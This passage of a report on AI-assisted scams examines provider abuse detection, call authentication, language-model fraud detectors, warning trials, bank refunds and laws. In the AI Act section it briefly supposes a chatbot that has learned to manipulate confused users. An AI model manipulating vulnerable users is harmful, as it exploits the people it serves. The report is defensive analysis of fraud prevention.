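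The reports also leave out the companies' APIs, which are an important route for scammers. OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT and several other products, and Anthropic's covers parts of its chat service, Claude.ai. Date Bait used OpenAI's API for part of its operation.

The European Commission has designated ChatGPT's search service as a very large search engine, so OpenAI has four months to meet additional requirements, according to Search Engine Journal. The service had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. Rules for search engines may do little to stop scammers who use ChatGPT to translate their messages.

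### Privacy and unknown error rates

Looking for abuse means examining conversations that users expected to be private. Someone may have told a chatbot about an illness, a divorce or a debt, and a false alarm could lead a stranger to read that conversation. Automated detectors reduce the number of chats that human reviewers read, but the detectors still have to process every user's chats.

Clio was designed to limit this intrusion. It removes personal details from its summaries, drops small groups of conversations, and has another model check the results for anything private. When a group looks suspicious, a small number of authorised staff can read the conversations behind it. These protections may not be complete, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how attackers might extract private information from such summaries. Dropping small groups can also hide new kinds of abuse. *CLIOPATRA* gives fewer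 than 50 chats as an example of a group small enough to drop, and with that cut-off, a new scam that had appeared in only 30 chats would stay hidden.

Lee and colleagues suggest another compromise for phone calls. Software on the phone could label the scammer's tactics and send only the labels, not the words spoken, to a forecasting service. In their test, a model that saw only the labels picked the call heading for a request for money 68% of the time, compared with 92% for one that also read the words.

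It would be easier to judge whether such intrusions are worthwhile if companies published how much abuse they miss and how many people they wrongly ban. These rates can be measured, at least roughly. Microsoft says its Bing search engine tracks both under-blocking and over-blocking. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published error rates for detecting fraud.

According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. Better detection would also raise the number, so the increase doesn't show that misuse grew eightfold. Anthropic also bans people for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as opening accounts from unsupported countries.

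Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. The true share of wrongful bans could be higher than 0.4%, because some innocent people don't appeal and others may lose. It could easily be lower than 11%, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. If 11% of all bans were wrong, more than a million accounts would have been affected.

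Missed abuse is harder to measure. A provider could have staff read a random sample of the conversations that its detectors had not flagged. If one in 10,000 involved fraud, staff would have to read about 10,000 private conversations to come across one case, and they might not recognise it.

Checking detectors against leads from other companies is less intrusive, because it doesn't require reading any more strangers' conversations. If WhatsApp tips off OpenAI about a gang, OpenAI could count how many of the gang's accounts its own detectors had already flagged. If they had flagged 20 out of 100, that would suggest they miss most scammers of that type. The estimate would be rough, because the gangs that WhatsApp notices may be unusually careless.

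## Protecting people during the call, at the bank and in law

An AI provider can't see what a scammer does with a privately run model, so some defences have to operate during the call or at the bank. The phone network can check a call before it connects, software can monitor the conversation for signs of fraud, the person who answers can verify the caller's story, and a bank can hold the payment.

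### Before the phone rings

US phone companies check many calls with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. It is meant to prevent spoofing, in which a caller makes a false number appear on the victim's screen. The caller's phone company adds a digital signature to the call, along with a grade:

- **A:** the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number.
- **B:** the company knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the right to the number.
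- **C:** the company can vouch for neither, as with many calls that arrive from abroad.

The company at the other end verifies the signature and uses the grade to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

The system authenticates the phone number but not the speaker. It uses only routing data, as the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains, so it can't detect a scam or an AI voice. A criminal who rents a number under a plausible business name may get the top rating, an A, for every call.

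Some phone companies also give out high grades too freely. In *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, cites an analysis of the ten companies that originated the most robocalls, which found that 89.4% of their calls carried an A. Some robocalls are legal, such as pharmacy reminders, so this isn't the share of scam calls with an A, but it does show that an A doesn't guarantee an honest caller.

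The system also has large gaps. It works only on internet-based phone networks, and only about 45% of US call traffic carries the top grade. It doesn't cover text messages or apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, where many romance-baiting scams take place. The Congressional Research Service reports that the system has received some credit for an 11% fall in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but that its effect on the total is hard to isolate because call volumes vary widely.

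In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter conditions for each grade and would require phone companies to make detailed checks on the companies whose calls they carry. Such checks could be effective if most bad calls come through a few companies. One firm told the FCC that 45 carriers accounted for 90% of the problem calls it had analysed, while the FCC's register lists 10,872 providers. The checks would become compulsory at least a year after the FCC published a final rule.

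### Detecting a scam from the sound or the words

During a call, software can analyse the sound of the caller's voice or the words spoken. Synthetic-speech detectors check the audio for traces left by speech-generation software. At the July 2026 Senate hearing, Ferraro urged wider use of detection technology, according to IANS's *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* (2026).

These detectors could help when a scammer clones a relative's voice, especially since people are unreliable at recognising clones. But a phone line removes some of the sound the detectors could use, and a detector trained on older speech software may miss speech from a newer system. Detectors also can't identify a scammer who speaks in their own voice. Even correctly detecting a synthetic voice may not show that a call is fraudulent, because honest companies use synthetic voices too.

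Detectors that analyse what is said on a call can catch both human and automated scammers. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, tested five large language models on transcripts of Chinese phone calls. After each speaker's turn, the model had to label the call as fraud or safe, using only the conversation so far. The researchers tested only detection, without warning anyone, and left a study with users for later.

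On transcripts of real calls, taken from public video sites, the models caught 98% to 100% of the scams, and 94% to 100% of their warnings were right. The researchers also tested the models on invented calls, deliberately including suspicious words in the harmless ones. The models still caught nearly every scam, but for four of the five, only 70% to 77% of warnings were right. Judging by their scores, the two worst models flagged about 41% of the harmless invented calls. One false alarm was for a call in which an airline agent mentioned a payment while rebooking a flight.

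The researchers then let the models answer "uncertain" and wait for more of the conversation. This reduced false alarms for most models on the invented calls, but the share of scams caught fell to between 90% and 98%. Warnings could also come later. In one call from a fake police officer, the original version gave a warning at the sixth utterance, when he mentioned credit card fraud. The more cautious version gave none until the tenth, when he asked for identity card details, and a victim who answered quickly might have given them before the warning came.

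### Why most warnings may be wrong

Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of scams and honest calls is a poor guide to how often a warning will be right in daily life, where scams are much rarer. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest calls. The table shows what would happen over 100,000 calls.

| | Number of calls | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
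| Scams | 100 | 95 |
| Honest calls | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 warnings, about 9%, are correct. Someone who answers ten calls a day would get a false alarm roughly every ten days and a scam call roughly every 100 days.

Catching more scams would barely change this. Even if the detector caught all 100, only about 9% of its warnings would be right. Cutting the original detector's false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%. The phone could also run the detector only on calls from unknown numbers. If 1 in 50 of those calls were a scam, about two-thirds of the original detector's warnings would be right.

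A warning that is right 9% of the time can still be useful, because it means the call is about 87 times as likely to be a scam as an average call. That is a good reason for someone to hang up and ring the bank, which takes a few minutes, but not for software to cut off the call automatically, since about 10 of every 11 calls it cut off would be from honest callers. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore the warnings or turn them off.

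### Whether warnings change what people think

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, tested warnings on people. They trained small language models on 571 Korean calls in which scammers posed as prosecutors, teaching the models to detect the scam and predict the scammer's next sentence. The researchers reasoned that people would be more certain a call was fraudulent if they saw the caller's words in advance.

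The best model classified 98% of test items correctly and wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. The best commercial model, which had no special training, classified 90% correctly. Every harmless item involved a real police officer issuing a summons, so the result doesn't show how the best model would handle a call from a dentist or a relative. A much smaller model that might run on a phone was right 94% of the time. Running the detector on the phone would avoid sending private conversations to a company.

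The researchers recruited 98 adults aged 20 to 59 for the experiment on people, and the main results cover 90 of them, in three groups of 30. Everyone heard the same fake prosecutor in five stages and read his words on a screen. One group got no warnings, and another got a single warning when he asked for financial information. The third group repeatedly saw predictions of his next sentence, along with a scam warning, the police logo and an alert tone.

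After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning they thought he was a scammer.

| Stage of the call | No warning | Single warning | Repeated predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes an invented case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Links the listener to the crime | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
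| Announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The three groups differed significantly in the last two stages (p = 0.04 and p = 0.02). Kim and colleagues found no significant difference overall between the single-warning group and the group with no warning. They conclude that repeated predictions keep people suspicious, while a single warning has only a temporary effect.

The single warning looks better on the scores. At the end of the call, people who had seen it were only 0.1 points less suspicious than those who had seen repeated predictions, and 1.2 points more suspicious than those who had seen nothing. The 1.2-point difference has a p-value of 0.02 on a standard test, uncorrected for the number of comparisons. The single warning could not have affected the first three stages, because it had not appeared yet. One well-timed warning may therefore have most of the effect of repeated predictions,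 and it would interrupt people less.

The experiment probably shows the predictions at their best, because the researchers showed only those they had judged accurate. They also told everyone beforehand that the caller might be a scammer, which made even the group without warnings suspicious. Nobody heard a real prosecutor, so it is unclear whether the warnings helped people tell a scammer from a real prosecutor or would have made them distrust any official.

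A real scammer can also dispute the warning, perhaps by claiming that the phone's software always reacts to confidential investigations or by sending a forged court document. Jane Isay's scammer had already told her that thieves controlled her bank, so a warning from the bank might have seemed to confirm his story.

### Checking the story another way

The simplest precaution is to hang up and call back on a number that the caller did not supply, such as the one on a bank card or a relative's usual number. This works against cloned voices, human impersonators and spoofed numbers, because the scammer does not control who answers. A number given in an alarming email is not safe to use, because ATHR, the criminal calling product, depends on people ringing such numbers.

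Scammers try to keep victims on the line so that they can't call the relative to check. Deborah Del Mastro reached her daughter only after sending the money. Someone who is too frightened to hang up can ask another person to make the call, or send a text from a second device. A relative who doesn't answer may be at work, so it helps to have other people to try, such as a colleague or flatmate of the relative.

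Families can also agree a password, as the FBI recommended in December 2024. It shouldn't appear online, so a pet's name is a poor choice. A scammer can claim that a relative is too upset to remember the password, and a real relative in trouble might forget it too. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove fraud, but it is a good reason to call the relative directly. The password doesn't protect against scammers who pose as bank employees or new online friends.

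These precautions take almost no effort, and it is clear why they should work, but there seem to be no trials of how often frightened people remember to use them. The nearest evidence comes from the ViKing experiment, in which a fifth of the participants protected the secret simply by putting the caller off.

When people have more time, they can ask a chatbot whether a suspicious message is a scam. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. It also reported that ChatGPT had correctly identified scams from every scam operation the company had banned since its previous report.

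OpenAI's estimate reflects well on its own product, and the company did not explain how it made it. Three is also the upper limit, because the estimate says "up to". Even an exact count of uses wouldn't compare the benefit with the harm, because a scammer can send one translated message to hundreds of people, while someone who checks a message usually protects only one. The estimate also doesn't show how often ChatGPT wrongly reassured people. ChatGPT is probably better at recognising a fake parking fine than a scam in the third week of a fake friendship, when the messages may contain nothing suspicious.

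### Training older adults

Deng and colleagues tested whether practice helps older people recognise fraud. They recruited 144 adults in China aged 50 or over, more than half of them in their 50s. Everyone first read a guide to warning signs in investment and health scams, such as a promise of high returns with little risk. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups:

- The "experiencers" chatted with a language model that played a scammer.
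- The "helpers" tried to protect a potential victim, also played by a model.
- The "observers" read conversations between a scammer and a victim.
- The control group did nothing more.

Participants then read two new scam conversations and picked out the warning signs. Helpers and experiencers did significantly better than the control group, and helpers also did better than observers. The training did not significantly change how confident people felt about recognising fraud.

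The helpers' success fits an earlier AARP experiment, cited in the paper, in which people who advised others against telephone fraud became less susceptible themselves. But the helpers also had more practice, because in 90% of their conversations they met all three warning signs they were supposed to learn. The experiencers met all three in only 35%, often because they lost interest in the scammer or ended the chat early, which is the right way to treat a scammer but gave them less to learn from.

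In a second test about a month later, with usable results from 84 people, the groups no longer differed significantly. The trained groups' scores had stayed roughly the same while the control group's had risen slightly, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the explanation. With only 17 to 31 people left in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference, so the study shows an immediate benefit but not whether it lasts.

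Both tests also contained only scams, so someone who had learned to suspect every message could have done well. The study therefore can't show whether the training would make people ignore a genuine message from their bank. It didn't measure whether anyone avoided a loss, either.

### Holding the payment

A bank can still prevent the loss after the scammer has persuaded the victim. It knows how much the customer normally spends and whether they have paid the recipient before. At the July hearing, Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association told senators that banks increasingly use AI to detect suspicious payments before the money leaves, according to IANS.

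Since 30 October 2024, UK banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while they investigate. That would give a parent who has been told their daughter was kidnapped enough time to find out that she is safe. The delay may not help someone who has trusted an online friend for two months and may tell the bank that the investment is genuine. Delays also hold up legitimate payments, such as house deposits, so false alarms are a problem for banks as well as for phone software.

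### Who pays when the bank doesn't stop it

In the United States, banks generally have to refund electronic payments that a thief makes from a customer's account, but not payments that the customer makes because of a scammer's lies. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment companies in the UK have had to refund most customers who lose money this way, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half.

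The receiving bank therefore loses money if it lets criminals open accounts. If it responds by closing money mules' accounts, scammers will have to pay more to collect and launder what they steal.

Banks may deduct up to £100 from a refund, and may refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning for no good reason. Neither rule applies to customers whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves from the scam.

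The rule covers only payments between UK accounts, and only when someone else controls the receiving account. It would not have covered a wire to Mexico like Del Mastro's. It also does not cover a victim who moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then sends it to a fake investment platform, which is a serious gap in protection against romance-baiting scams.

Early results suggest the rule has helped the people it covers. In its first three months, victims got back 86% of the money they lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule. The figure excludes losses the rule doesn't cover.

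The main objection is that people who expect a refund will take less care. If this effect were large, the number of successful scams should have risen. UK Finance, which represents banks, counted about 8% fewer cases of this type of fraud in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, although the amount stolen rose by about 12%. The fall in cases is some evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Banks improved their checks over the same period, and cases might have fallen further if people had been as careful as before.

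The objection is also more convincing for some scams than for others. A shopper may take a chance on a suspiciously cheap phone if the bank will cover the loss, but a mother who thinks kidnappers have her daughter isn't thinking about refunds.

American banks have argued for a different division of responsibility. Benda told senators that technology and phone companies should share it, because the best way to prevent fraud is to stop criminals from reaching the victim. This is reasonable, since a bank usually becomes involved last, but banks would also save money if other companies shared the cost.

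### What the law covers

Fraud was illegal long before anyone used AI for it. Newer rules mostly make particular methods easier to punish or impose duties on companies whose services criminals use.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach criminals abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices (US) | Anyone who calls a mobile phone with an artificial voice without consent | Yes on paper, if the person they call is in the US |
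| FTC impersonation rule (US) | Anyone who poses as a business or government body | Yes on paper, if the fraud harms people in the US |
| AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities (EU) | Companies and others that supply AI systems or use them professionally | Yes on paper, if they supply the system, or people use its output, in the EU |
| AI Act's disclosure duties (EU) | Companies that supply chatbots or software that generates media, and professional users who create deepfakes | Yes on paper, on the same terms |
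| Reimbursement rule (UK) | Banks and payment companies | No, but victims can get a refund even if nobody catches the criminal |

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore generally need consent before using such a voice to call a mobile phone, and must identify themselves at the start of the call.

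The ruling may cover cloned-voice calls to a single family. The Act restricts calls made with an autodialer (equipment that generates and dials numbers automatically) "or" an artificial voice, so the voice alone should be enough. The Congressional Research Service suggests otherwise, arguing that such a call is legally a robocall only if the caller also uses an autodialer. It is less clear how the Act treats a criminal who speaks while software changes his voice.

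The ban on unsolicited artificial voices may become narrower. Swenson reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) that in October 2026 the FCC was considering a request to let political groups use them in calls to mobile phones. Some laws against deceiving voters would still apply. A critic at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, warned that the change would weaken a major deterrent.

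The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, lets the agency seek refunds and penalties in federal court from people who pose as a business or a government body. The rule would apply to a fake bank employee or to the fake law firms that targeted earlier fraud victims. It does not cover someone who poses as a private person, such as Del Mastro's daughter. The FTC proposed in 2024 to extend the rule to impersonation of individuals but does not appear to have done so.

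The EU's AI Act is the only law in the table that directly addresses chatbots that exploit their own users. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed for it, so a company can break it unintentionally. This could make it useful against a chatbot that has learned to manipulate confused users. Investigators would still have to prove the distortion and the likely harm, and the ban does not explicitly mention loneliness. In the United States, similar complaints have mostly gone to court under consumer protection and other general laws.

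The Act's disclosure duties began to apply in August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that users know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious, and professional users must disclose deepfakes. Companies must also add machine-readable marks to synthetic speech, images and video, but an amendment in July 2026 gave them a few more months to do this for products already on sale. Clear disclosure could protect confused users such as Thongbue Wongbandue, but scammers will leave it out.

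### Reaching criminals abroad

Laws that apply to foreign criminals are hard to enforce against people in Cambodia or Myanmar, and even domestic penalties often go unpaid. The FCC can impose fines but has to ask the Department of Justice to collect them. It referred nine cases between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department pursued two.

The FCC has more power over the phone companies that carry the calls. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers' information more carefully. In August 2025 the FCC also removed more than 1,300 providers from its register, so other companies must refuse their calls. In November 2026 it voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026). These measures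 can block a foreign scammer's calls without an arrest, but the scammer can look for another phone company or move to a messaging app.

Congress is considering similar measures. One version of the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act would require phone companies to post a $100,000 bond before carrying calls in the United States, which they could lose if they let illegal calls through. The bond would be a small expense for a large company but might seriously burden an honest small one. Another bill, the QUIET Act, would require robocalls to disclose when they use AI to imitate a person, and would double the maximum penalties for using AI to impersonate someone in order to defraud. The higher penalties would matter only if authorities could find the caller and collect the money.

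At the July hearing on AI and older people, senators promoted bills that would create a national anti-scam strategy and a central site for reporting fraud, and would also fund or require police training and research on how AI affects older people, according to IANS. The bills would mainly give work to government agencies rather than place new duties on AI companies. A central reporting site could help victims if it passed each complaint to their bank while the money was still recoverable. None of the bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.
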